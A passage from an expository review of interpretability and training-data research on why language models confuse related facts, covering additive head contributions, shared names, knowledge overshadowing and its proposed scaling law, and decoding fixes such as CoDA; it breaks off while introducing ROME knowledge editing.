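Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, describe a mechanism that could lead a model to favor words that often appear with a subject when it recalls a fact. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations and studied them mainly in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

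Their method relies on the residual stream being a running total. The conversion from that total to token scores is nearly linear, so the researchers could convert each component's addition separately and see how much it raised or lowered the score of any token:

score of a token ≈ sum of the contributions from all attention heads and MLP layers

They could also split an attention head's contribution according to the words it read from. This gave them four groups of components at the final position:

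- Subject heads read the name and add attributes of the subject. They add many of the same ones whatever the question is, so one of them raises "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads read the question and add answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads read both, and tend to favour the right answer.
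- MLP layers raise many answers of the right type, much as relation heads do.

The four groups' contributions add up, so no single group has to pick out the answer. For the Colosseum, subject heads might raise the scores of "Rome", "Italy" and "Italian" while relation heads raise those of "Spain", "Italy" and "France". "Italy" then scores highest because both sets of heads raise it. Across the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, leaving out several components that lowered scores.

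The wrong answers don't disappear in the process. When the prompt asked for the Eiffel Tower's country, "France" came first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. Applied directly to the vector for Michael Jordan's name, one head that is important for questions about countries gives "USA" but also "Chicago". Another such head gives "Sweden" for the physicist Niels Bohr, who was Danish. (These readings assume that the head attends only to the name, so its contribution in a real prompt may be weaker.)

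The following sum shows how this could lead a model to give the wrong birthplace for Obama. It uses the four groups from the study, but the numbers are invented, and each answer is treated as a single token for simplicity.

| | Honolulu | Chicago | New York | president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
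| MLP layers | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If these were the only four candidates, "Chicago" would have a probability of 77% and "Honolulu" 10%. "President" has the strongest association with the name but gets almost no support from the question. "New York" is a typical city but gets no support from the name. "Chicago" gets some support from both. The mixed heads favour "Honolulu" by one point, but the other components favour "Chicago" by three points.

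If the model had seen Obama's birthplace stated more often, and the mixed heads' contribution to "Honolulu" had risen from 2.5 to 5.0, "Honolulu" would total 8.5 and be the most likely answer, with a probability of about 59%. Lowering the subject heads' contribution to "Chicago" from 3.0 to 0.5 would also make "Honolulu" the most likely answer, but with a probability of only 35%, because its total would not be much higher than those of the other candidates.

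Removing the subject heads wouldn't help. "Honolulu" would fall to 4.5 and "Chicago" to 5.0, leaving "New York" highest at 5.5. The model would still be wrong about Obama, but with the sort of guess it might make about Brenda Johnston. Raising every city's score by the same amount wouldn't help either, because the same city would still score highest.

Some of the evidence for the additive account is causal. The researchers cut each group's direct route to the output in turn, and the loss rose for every relation they reported, by between 11% and 714%. If we convert the reported losses back into probabilities, the typical probability of the right answer on questions about countries would fall from about 60% to 17% without the subject heads, and to about 2% without the relation heads. The researchers also swapped the outputs of the leading relation heads between prompts about different subjects.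 This did little harm on average, as we would expect if those heads mostly ignore the subject.

However, the model ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens on these prompts, usually first. Applying the account to errors is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations look almost the same as correct answers at the final position, as we would expect if both come from the same kind of sum and differ only in which answer gets the most support.

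The roles of the heads may also be less distinct in bigger models. In Pythia-6.9B, one head read only the words of the question and still gave "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the question's words to the name, the head again gave the same sports for everyone. Information about the subject had evidently moved to the question's words before the head read them. The contributions still add together in such a model, but they are harder to attribute to the subject or the relation.

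Chughtai and colleagues suggest that training doesn't remove these stray contributions because they barely increase the loss as long as the right answer scores well above the others. If so, they could lead the model to a wrong answer when its link to the right one is weak.

### One name, two subjects

A subject head can only read what earlier layers have put at the name, so the confusion may already be present before the head reads it. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) studied how Pythia-2.8B gets from the tokens of a name to a fact about that person, using about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

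A model can't store everything about Adam Smith under the token "Adam" or "Smith", because other people, such as Adam Driver and Will Smith, share those names. One research team's best guess is that early attention layers first bring the parts of a name together at its last token, and several early MLP layers then turn the combination into a single vector for the person. Later layers can read attributes from this vector, such as the sport an athlete plays.

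A short calculation shows why the combination matters. Suppose that Adam Driver and Will Smith are actors, while Adam Smith and an invented Will Driver are economists. Let each part of the name add a fixed amount to a score that should be positive for actors and negative for economists. Then we need

Adam + Driver > 0 and Will + Smith > 0

Adam + Smith < 0 and Will + Driver < 0

Adding up the first line gives a positive total for the four parts, but the second gives a negative total for the same parts. No numbers can satisfy both, so the model needs something that responds to "Adam" and "Smith" occurring together.

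The researchers couldn't find a single neuron or layer that does the lookup. It seems to be spread over several layers, and they don't think they met their main goal of fully explaining how it works. They also warn that they are generalising from facts about athletes.

When two people share a name, a model can give the wrong fact even if its lookup works perfectly. If the prompt begins with "Michael Jordan", the vector at "Jordan" is the same whether the user means the basketball player or the computer scientist, because attention at that position can't use later words. That one vector has to hold whatever the model has learned about both men. Words before the name can separate them, as in "The computer scientist Michael Jordan", but words after it can only affect what later layers take from the vector. A question about a birthplace does little to show which man is meant, since both men have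 one.

The vector may also represent a third Jordan, the country. When Chughtai and colleagues applied one of Pythia's country heads to the name "Michael Jordan", its top tokens were "Jordan" and "Nile".

Shared names also complicate the counts in the Pile. The 246 documents that contain both "Tim Mitchell" and "London" may be about different people named Tim Mitchell. GPT-J may have given a city loosely associated with the right man, a city connected to a different Tim Mitchell, or just a common city, and we can't tell which from the counts.

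Similar names should be easier to tell apart than identical ones, because their tokens differ and the lookup can respond to the difference. For example, the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated the direction for unknown subjects that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2. But a similar name can share most of its tokens with a famous one, and a lookup spread over several layers might respond to part of the name.

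### Names with a preferred meaning

In *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024), Sedova, Litschko and colleagues measured how often models choose the wrong meaning of a name. They collected 49 company names that also refer to something else, such as an animal, a place or a person. All six models they tested could describe both meanings when the prompt specified which one to describe.

The researchers tested which meaning a model defaulted to by giving it lists of these names and asking it to group them by what they had in common. They then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as the founding year of Apple or the birth date of Disney. In some prompts they added a hint, such as "company Apple". The figures show how often each model used the right meaning.

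| | Preferred meaning, no hint | Other meaning, no hint | Preferred meaning, hint | Other meaning, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 87.8% | 63.3% | 95.9% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 85.7% | 98.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 83.7% | 100% | 89.8% |
| Average of all six models | 85.4% | 74.5% | 99.0% | 85.1% |

With 49 names, each name accounts for about two percentage points. Without a hint, the gap was five names for GPT-4o and one for Llama 3, so the bias varied widely between the models.

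Models tended to prefer the meaning that was more popular on Wikipedia. The company Boeing is about one and a half times as popular as its founder, William Boeing, and no model took "Boeing" to mean the man when asked for a birth date without a hint. For Versace, Tesla and Disney, the person is more popular than the company, and models tended to choose the person. This is again a correlation, since the researchers didn't change how often a model had seen each meaning.

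Some of these failures are false statements, such as giving a company's founding date as a person's date of birth. Others are closer to misunderstandings. When asked for the gender of "Amazon", the Mixtral model replied that Amazon is a company and so has no gender, which is true of the company. The researchers scored only which meaning a model adopted, not whether its answer was accurate, so an average score of 74.5% doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers were false.

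The test also makes namesakes easier to tell apart than two people would be. A birth date rules out a company, but it doesn't rule out either Michael Jordan. Companies and Greek goddesses also appear in very different texts, while two athletes with the same name may not, which could make the athletes even harder to separate. I expect more errors between namesakes of the same kind, but Sedova and colleagues' results can't establish that.

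### Tracing an answer to fragments of the prompt

The words around a name in a prompt have associations too. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, treat a wrong answer as the result of competing fragments. One of their prompts describes a successful singer born in New York and ends "He is El". The right continuation is Elvis Crespo, but the open model Olmo-7B produced Elton John, who was born in England. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John more likely, although that detail, if anything, counts against him. Elton John wrote songs for the film, and the model apparently responded more to the title than to the word "never".

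A fragment in this sense is any selection of tokens from the prompt in their original order, including tokens that aren't next to each other. The researchers define its association with an answer as

Ψ = log [P(answer, given that the prompt contains the fragment) ÷ P(answer)]

If a model gave "London" in 2% of all its answers but in 20% of its answers to prompts containing "Tim Mitchell", the ratio would be 10 and Ψ, its natural logarithm, would be about 2.3. If the fragments in a prompt act independently, an answer's log probability is its baseline log probability plus the sum of Ψ over all the fragments. This is a strong assumption because fragments overlap. "Obama" may make Chicago more likely while "Obama" and "born" together make Honolulu more likely, and every prompt that contains the longer fragment also contains the shorter one.

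The framework covers missing facts as well as mixed ones. When no fragment is strongly associated with any answer, as with a very rare fact, the outcome depends largely on chance. When one fragment strongly favours a wrong answer, the model gives it with confidence. Under a simplified model of attention, the researchers also show that the frequency of a fragment limits how strongly training can correct its associations. A rare fragment that points to the right answer may therefore never become strong enough to beat a common one. (The same imbalance matters when a question sets several conditions and one of them is rare.)

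To find the fragment behind an error, the researchers made 512 variations of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. They searched for the tokens whose presence best predicted the wrong answer, adding one token at a time and keeping the 20 best fragments at each step. They then replaced everything in the prompt except the chosen fragment with other material, ranging from random tokens to sentences written by ChatGPT, and checked whether the same wrong answer came back.

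With the new method, keeping half of the prompt's tokens reproduced the wrong answer 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B. The best standard method for finding influential tokens scored 19.8% and 27.5%. The comparison slightly favors the new method because, unlike the older ones, it searches for exactly what the test measures. On biographies, the category closest to the errors discussed here, the new method's rates were lower, at 29% in Llama and 17.3% in Olmo, though the older methods never exceeded 5%.

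Because these tests change the prompt, they give evidence that a fragment can cause the wrong answer. They don't show where in the network this happens.

The clearest example resembles a confusion of similar names. The researchers gave GPT-4o the web address of a scientific paper and asked for a summary. The model instead described a much more famous paper, which introduced a training method called Adam. The part of the prompt that caused the error was mostly the archive's address and the first digits of the paper's number. When the researchers changed the later digits and replaced the rest of the prompt with gibberish, or with a sentence about a cat, GPT-4o still named the Adam paper. The archive numbers its papers by date and both papers are from 2014, so their numbers start with the same digits.

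Sun and colleagues then looked for the source of such associations in Dolma, the public text that Olmo's developers trained it on. For each fragment and wrong answer, they calculated

share = documents containing the fragment and the wrong answer ÷ documents containing the fragment

This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the fragment reproduced the wrong answer in Olmo. This strong correlation fits the idea that the model learned the associations from the text. But the researchers didn't alter the text and retrain the model, so they haven't shown that the text caused the wrong answers. Some of the correlation could also come from pooling different kinds of question, since a wrong answer drawn from a short list of possibilities will tend to appear often both in documents and in the model's output.

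### Larger and newer models

Larger models make fewer of these errors but have not clearly stopped making them. Kang and Choi found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also less accurate on facts whose subject and answer rarely occur together, though they had to use counts from the Pile instead of OpenAI's training text. They measured only accuracy for these models, so the finding that a more common word displaced the right answer in 38% of errors applies only to GPT-J. GPT-4o did better than most of the other models on ambiguous names but still favored one meaning.

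Those models are now at least two years old, and tests of newer ones haven't settled the question. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones, but their results don't show whether it gave a more common fact about the same subject instead of the right one. The newer models that claimed to recognise invented names in *When the Text Is Silent* may have confused them with similar real names, or may just have been too ready to say they recognised a name.

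Access to search makes the errors harder to notice in everyday use. Sun and colleagues got the GPT-4o answers through OpenAI's API, and they note that the web version might have looked up the paper.

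## Why do facts get mixed when a question sets several conditions?

When a question sets several conditions, a model can give an answer that meets some of them but not all. For example, if a user asks for a famous singer in North Korea, a model may answer "Kim Jong Un". He is famous and lives in North Korea, but he is the country's leader, not a singer.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate knowledge overshadowing. A common condition in a question, here "North Korea", outweighs a rarer one, here "singer", so the model answers as if the rarer one were absent.

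As with Obama and Chicago, this error could come from a missing fact or from mixed-up facts, depending on whether the model has learned about any North Korean singer.

### Measuring the effect

Suppose two questions share most of their wording, and each adds one detail of its own. The training text contains many examples of the first question (the common one) and few of the second (the rare one). Overshadowing means that the rare detail hardly changes what the model is likely to answer:

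P(answer | shared wording and rare detail) ≈ P(answer | shared wording)

Most training examples with the shared wording lead to the common answer, so the model gives that answer to both questions. The researchers measure this with the relative hallucination rate:

R = P(common answer | rare question) ÷ P(common answer | common question)

The division adjusts for how well the model has learned the common fact, since a model that never learned the common answer can't give it by mistake. If a model gives the common answer to 45 of 100 rare questions and 90 of 100 common ones, R is 45 ÷ 90, or 50%. If a less well-trained model gives it to 30 of the rare questions and 40 of the common ones, R is higher, at 75%, even though that model makes fewer of these errors.

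R also leaves out every other kind of wrong answer. In the first model, the remaining 55 answers to rare questions could all be right or all be wrong, and R would still be 50%.

### Counts in a public training text

Much the same team had introduced the term a year earlier in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They asked Olmo-7B questions with two conditions and counted how often the common and rare combinations occur in Dolma, the public text it was trained on.

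| Request | Some of Olmo's wrong answers | Mentions of the common and rare combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding female AI scientists | Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men | 431 and 0 |
| Outstanding male nurses | A man from football and a woman | 112,177 and 5,124 |
| Outstanding black scientists | Two white scientists and an Asian one | 120,650 and 15,204 |
| Famous homosexual marriages | Barack and Michelle Obama | 15,446 and 4,045 |
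| Who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity | Albert Einstein | 11,365 and 7,265 |

In each case the answer matches the more common combination, as the idea predicts. But the ratios range from about 22 to 1 for nurses to 1.6 to 1 for the question about Einstein, so frequency alone probably doesn't explain the Einstein answer. The word "not" may also have played a part, since language models often overlook it, whatever the topic.

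The zero in the first row must be an undercount that missed some of the ways a text can show that an AI scientist is a woman. Olmo correctly included Fei-Fei Li in its list of female AI scientists, so it had evidently learned about at least one. The five examples were also hand-picked, and they include no cases in which Olmo satisfied a rare condition, so they can't show how often an imbalance leads to an error.

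### Varying the imbalance in training

To control the frequencies, the researchers fine-tuned five open models on invented facts, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had already learned. One question asks when Rickard Macleod conducted groundbreaking research in psychology, and its answer is 2028. The imbalance ratio is the number of training examples that support the common fact for each one that supports the rare fact. The researchers set it at 10, 25, 50 or 100 to 1. These are the relative hallucination rates for questions about when an event happened:

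| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 43.0% | 55.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 24.0% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 45.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.8 billion) | 23.1% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |

The rate rose with the ratio in every model. In Llama-2, it also rose for questions that asked where an event happened (from 51.2% to 74.4%), asked for a person's gender (57.8% to 68.2%) or contained a negation (72.7% to 83.0%). Because the researchers set the ratios themselves, these results are much better evidence than the Dolma counts that imbalance causes these errors.

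It is less clear that all four tasks test the kind of error made about the North Korean singer. The 2025 paper prints a training sample from the location task in which five unrelated events all have the answer "Dubai", including one in which the composer Sylvano Bussotti discovers jazz. A sixth event, in which the toy company Majorette moves its headquarters from Paris to London, has the answer "Istanbul". Nothing about the sixth event suggests Istanbul, so the model has to memorise the pairing. If it answers "Dubai", it has given the usual answer to questions of that form, much like the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues found after fine-tuning. A model that answers "Kim Jong Un" to the question about the singer has used one condition and neglected another.

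The tests may also be small. According to the 2025 paper, each ordinary-language task has ten sets of facts per ratio, and its examples put one rare statement in each set. If each rate comes from only ten rare questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The trend is unlikely to be due to chance, since the rise is steady across models and tasks, but differences of a few points are weak evidence.

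### Why the common answer might spread

Zhang and colleagues attribute overshadowing to over-generalisation. A model trained on many different events in Dubai learns to ignore the details of the event, which works for nearly all of its training examples. It then also ignores them for the one event where they matter.

The 2024 paper tested this in two ways. First, it measured how far different training examples pushed the model's parameters in the same direction, which it used as a sign of how well the model generalises. Hallucination rates rose and fell with this measure. Second, it strengthened weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small and usually improves generalisation, and the hallucination rate rose too. The second test is stronger evidence because it changed the training instead of only comparing two measurements, though weight decay may also affect how well a model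 retains rare facts.

They also derived a mathematical limit on the error for the common fact. Leaving out constant factors, it is

true error ≤ training error + 2μ × complexity + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2m)

The true error is the model's expected error on new examples of the common pattern. The complexity term measures how easily the model could fit random noise. Here m is the number of training examples of the common fact, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. As the shared wording gets longer relative to the detail, μ gets smaller.

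With δ at 5%, the last term is 0.39 for 10 examples and 0.12 for 100. So the guarantee for the common pattern gets tighter with more examples of it, and the researchers point out that hallucination rates rise under the same conditions.

However, the formula doesn't include the rare fact. It sets an upper limit on a model's error on new cases of the common pattern, and a model could do well on those and still learn the exception. Lowering that limit doesn't guarantee a lower error either. Another weakness is that the argument about length assumes the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data late in training. The rare question always has the rare answer in that data, so if the assumption held for rare questions too, the model would answer them correctly and no overshadowing would occur.

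So the mathematics is compatible with over-generalisation but doesn't derive it. The weight decay experiment is better support.

### A law for the error rate

The 2025 paper proposes that the relative hallucination rate increases with the logarithm of three quantities:

R(P) = α log(P ÷ P₀)

R(L) = β log(L ÷ L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S ÷ S₀)

P is the imbalance ratio, L is the relative length and S is the number of parameters in the model. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Under a law of this form, each doubling of P adds the same number of percentage points to the rate, so going from 10:1 to 20:1 raises it as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1.

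The relative length compares the whole prompt with the detail that the model may overlook:

L = (length of shared wording + length of detail) ÷ length of detail

In the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", the detail is "singer" and the other six words are shared, so L is (6 + 1) ÷ 1, or 7. The law predicts more errors if a user adds more text around "singer".

The researchers illustrate the effect of length with GPT-4o. When they asked how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when the box was opened, the model answered 0%. When they listed the contents of the box at greater length, including something radioactive, it answered 50%. The longer version is also closer to the famous thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive, so the content of the added words may have mattered, not just their number.

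For better control, the researchers trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens. They varied the ratio from 2:1 to 100:1, the relative length up to 100, and the model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one at a time. The paper's text gives the data set's size as 19.6 million tokens, but its table gives 1.96 million. Either is tiny for a model with 7 billion parameters, which would have hundreds or thousands of parameters per token.

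They then used the lines fitted to this artificial data to predict hallucination rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary-language tasks. The tasks included dates and places, the order of events, and comparisons such as whether 9.8 is greater than 9.11. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%. If the actual rate were 50%, a prediction with that error would be 46% or 54%.

This would let a developer estimate the errors before training a model, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results. At a ratio of 10:1, Llama-2-7B had a rate of 45.7% on event times and 72.7% on negation, so any single prediction would be wrong by at least 23% for one of them. The relative lengths may have differed between the tasks, the 2025 experiments may have gone differently, or the researchers may have adjusted the line for each task. In the last case, the law would predict how fast errors increase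 but not how common they are to begin with.

The shape of the law also fits some of the 2024 results poorly. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how many percentage points each doubling of the ratio added.

| | From 10:1 to 25:1 | From 25:1 to 50:1 | From 50:1 to 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, event times | 3.6 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-1B, random tokens | 31.3 | 14.4 | 4.8 |

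The increase more than triples across the first row and shrinks to less than a sixth of its initial value across the second. Under a logarithmic law, it would stay constant within each row.

Pythia-1B's increase had to shrink because its rate had already reached 94.7% at 50:1. R can exceed 100% only if a model gives the common answer more often to rare questions than to common ones, so in practice the rate levels off. A straight line through the first and last event-time figures for Llama-2 would reach 100% at a ratio of about 1,500 to 1 and keep rising, and real text can easily contain larger imbalances. An S-shaped curve would stay within the possible range, though it might not fit every task either.

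A higher imbalance ratio raised the rate in both sets of experiments, so the direction of the effect seems much better established than the logarithmic formula, which is probably an approximation that works over a limited range.

### Do larger models do worse?

The most surprising part of the law is that larger models should make more of these errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at compressing what they learn, and so merge rare facts into common patterns more readily. The 2024 tests with random tokens give only weak support for this:

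| Model | Rate at 10:1 | Rate at 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Phi-2 (2.8 billion) | 72.5% | 99.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 76.6% | 98.3% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 78.5% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
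| Mistral-7B | 74.3% | 100.0% | 90.6% |

The Pythia models share a design, so they give the clearest comparison across sizes. Their average rate barely changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and rose by less than four points at 2.8 billion. At 100:1, the smallest Pythia model had a higher rate than the largest. Phi-2 is the same size as the largest Pythia model, but their average rates differ by 6.6 points, more than the full range among the Pythia models.

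The training settings also differed. The researchers updated the Pythia models and Phi-2 after every 16 examples, but updated GPT-J, Llama-2 and Mistral after every example. With the same number of passes through the data, the three largest models received 16 times as many updates. This could have raised or lowered their rates, so the comparison with the smaller models is hard to interpret.

Overshadowing can fade as training continues. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random tokens and measured the relative rate after each pass, using 500 common and 500 rare questions. The rate often approached 100% early on and eventually fell to 0%. Larger models began overshadowing sooner but recovered faster.

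Whether a larger model looks worse can depend on when the researchers stop training. The larger model may have the higher error rate early in training, because it has already learned the common pattern, and the lower rate later, because it has already learned the exceptions.

Huang and colleagues attribute the recovery to a change in which examples contribute most to the loss. At first, the common facts account for most of the loss, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned them, the rare facts make up a larger share of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the model's errors on them. The researchers measured this shift and found that it coincided with the recovery.

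Their experiments held the total amount of data constant, so a higher imbalance ratio left the models with far fewer rare facts to memorise as exceptions. With six tokens per statement, 2.6 million tokens hold about 433,000 statements. About 72,000 of these state rare facts at a ratio of 5:1, compared with about 4,300 at 100:1. This would explain why the models also recovered faster at higher ratios, which looks like the opposite of what the law predicts.

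Zhang and colleagues report training their models from scratch until they converged, so we might expect them to have found a recovery too. Perhaps they stopped too early to see one. At 100:1, rare statements make up only about 1% of the examples, so the overall loss can look stable while the model still gets most of the rare facts wrong. We can't easily compare how long the two teams trained, partly because the size of Zhang and colleagues' data set is uncertain.

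Larger models are generally better at recalling rare facts, as Kandpal and colleagues found with BLOOM and Calderon and colleagues found with Gemma 3. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim about size, because R counts only one kind of error. Suppose two models answer every common question correctly, and then each answers 100 rare questions (the numbers are invented):

| | Right answer | Common answer | Another wrong answer | R |
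|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40% |
| Larger model | 45 | 50 | 5 | 50% |

The larger model gets more than twice as many rare questions right, but it has the higher relative hallucination rate. Most of its errors follow a common pattern, while the smaller model's errors are more scattered. Zhang and colleagues' results could therefore be compatible with better recall in larger models. To find out, researchers would need to report how many of each model's answers are correct, how many are errors that follow the pattern, and how many are other errors.

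### Conditions as constraints

Overshadowing explains errors by what was common in the training data. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) instead examines what happens inside a model while it produces an answer. The paper treats each condition in a question as a constraint with its own test, and an answer is correct only if it passes every test.

One of their prompts is a request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939. *The Old Man and the Sea* meets the first constraint but not the second, because it came out in 1952. A question about one fact, such as the year of Michael Jordan's birth, has a single constraint.

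The researchers studied the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using more than 40,000 prompts in ten sets. In three of the sets, each prompt had two constraints. These prompts asked for books by author and date, Nobel Prize winners by city of birth, and words by first and last letter.

They measured the contribution that attention carried to the final position from the words expressing a constraint, such as a basketball player's name. This contribution was usually large when the model was right and small when it was wrong. The attention weights also predicted players' popularity, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. This fits a later finding by Cheang and colleagues that information flows weakly from unfamiliar names.

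To predict errors, the researchers trained a simple probe on the attention weights, called SAT Probe. It estimates the chance that the answer meets each constraint, then multiplies the estimates. If the probe gave "North Korea" a 95% chance and "singer" a 30% chance, it would give the whole answer

0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5%

The probe usually predicted errors slightly less accurately than the model's own confidence in its answer. But the probe can indicate which constraint the answer is likely to fail, while confidence is a single figure for the whole answer. Combining the two worked best in most cases.

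These results are correlations. The researchers didn't increase attention to a neglected condition and check whether the answer improved, but they suggest doing so in future work. They also found cases in which the model attended to a condition and still gave a wrong answer, so low attention can't explain every failure.

In the constraint account, a question is also harder when few answers fit, which has little to do with imbalance. The models did worse when few English words had the right first and last letters. In those cases, most words that meet one constraint fail the other, so a model that satisfies only one is unlikely to be right by luck.

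The two accounts may describe the same failure at different stages. In training, the model learns that a detail rarely changes the answer, and later its attention heads take little information from that detail. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When overshadowing declined during training, heads appeared that gave more than 20% of their attention to the distinguishing token, one of five in the prompt. When overshadowing increased, some of these heads disappeared.

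However, a condition can be easy to recognise and still have little influence. The word "female" is common, so unfamiliarity with it presumably doesn't explain why Olmo named men, but its combination with "AI scientist" was rare. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the popularity of individual names, which wouldn't reveal this kind of imbalance. Applying their probe to questions like those put to Olmo could show whether attention to "female" is low when the model names a man.

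Larger Llama-2 models attended more to the conditions in a question and answered more questions correctly, including those about less popular subjects. They also did better on questions that asked for a word meeting certain conditions, no matter how few words qualified. Since the models come from one family and span a tenfold range of sizes, this is good evidence that larger models handle conditions better overall, but it doesn't show which wrong answers they give.

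### Subtracting the common answer

If a model gives a common answer because one word in the question has too little influence, increasing that word's influence might help. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 method, CoDA (contrastive decoding to amplify overshadowed knowledge), does this without further training.

The method first removes words from the question one at a time and compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without each word, to find one that the model may be overlooking. It then scores each plausible token by

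score = log P(token | full question) − log P(token | question without the word)

A token gets a high score if the word made it more likely. The method excludes tokens with less than 1% of the top token's probability, so that it doesn't promote very unlikely ones. Tokens that are plausible only when the word is present get a similar score.

In another of the paper's examples, a Qwen model names Yoshua Bengio when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning. To use invented numbers, suppose the model gives Bengio's name a probability of 30% with the word "African" in the question and 40% without it, and gives an African researcher's name 5% with the word and 0.5% without it. Using natural logarithms, Bengio's score is ln(30 ÷ 40), or about −0.3, and the African researcher's is ln(5 ÷ 0.5), or about 2.3. The method therefore chooses the African researcher, even though the model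 gave that name a much lower probability.

The researchers tested CoDA on the chat version of Llama-2-7B and on Mistral-7B. The figures are percentages of answers that exactly matched the right one. "Ordinary" means always choosing the most likely token.

| Test | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, CoDA | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with an altered ending | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
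| Translated proverbs | 47.5% | 56.2% | 49.4% | 58.6% |
| Hate speech prevention | 9.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| History of science | 33.4% | 38.9% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
| Text with a substituted answer | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Event times | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |

CoDA improved every result and beat the other methods tested, such as asking the model to reason first. The gains listed in the paper's summary as 27.9%, 13.1% and 18.3% are in percentage points, and each is the best result from a group of tests. The first comes from Mistral on random tokens, and the other two from Llama-2 on proverbs and on substituted answers. On the four tests in the upper rows, all from a collection called MemoTrap, the average gain was about nine points for each model.

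Several of the tests measure whether a model follows its prompt when a familiar pattern suggests a different answer, rather than whether it recalls facts. In the proverb test, the model has to complete "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts" because the instructions ask for it. In the substituted-answer test, it has to give a name from the text in its prompt, even if it has learned a different answer. The tests with event times and random tokens are closer to the errors discussed here.

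Nobody can guess a randomly chosen token from the wording of a question, so when CoDA raised Llama-2's score on the random-token questions from 20.8% to 46.8%, the model had probably already stored many of the additional rare facts. The common answers had outweighed them. The remaining errors may include facts that the model never stored and facts that the method failed to bring out.

CoDA works only if the overlooked word still has some effect. If overshadowing were complete, removing the word would change nothing, every token would score zero, and the method would have no basis for choosing between them. The researchers found that CoDA became less effective as the imbalance ratio and relative length increased.

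Repeating the neglected condition was much less reliable in their 2024 tests. At a ratio of 100:1, it reduced Llama-2's rate on event times from 70.5% to 64.5%, but at 25:1 it raised the rate from 50.4% to 55.6%. An earlier form of the contrastive method reduced the same starting rates to 52.4% and 31.4%.

On general tests, CoDA made little difference. Llama-2's score rose from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions and from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA, but fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU and from 75.6% to 73.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Subtracting the common answer helps when a neglected condition should have changed it, but on most ordinary questions the common answer may well be right.

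## What do knowledge-editing experiments show about facts that interfere with each other?

Knowledge editing changes a model's parameters to alter its output about a chosen fact, whereas CoDA changes only how the output words are selected. Developers want to use knowledge editing to correct mistakes and update old facts without retraining the model. Researchers can also use it to study interference, by changing one fact and checking which others become wrong.

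### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the MLP layers that matter most for recall. They then tested their conclusion by rewriting facts in one of those layers with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

An MLP layer has two matrices of weights with a simple nonlinear step between them. ROME leaves the first matrix as it is. The vector that comes out of the nonlinear step is the key, k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the value, v, which the layer adds to the residual stream:

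v = Wk

On this view, W is a memory. Given the key for the Space Needle, it returns a value containing information about the Space Needle.

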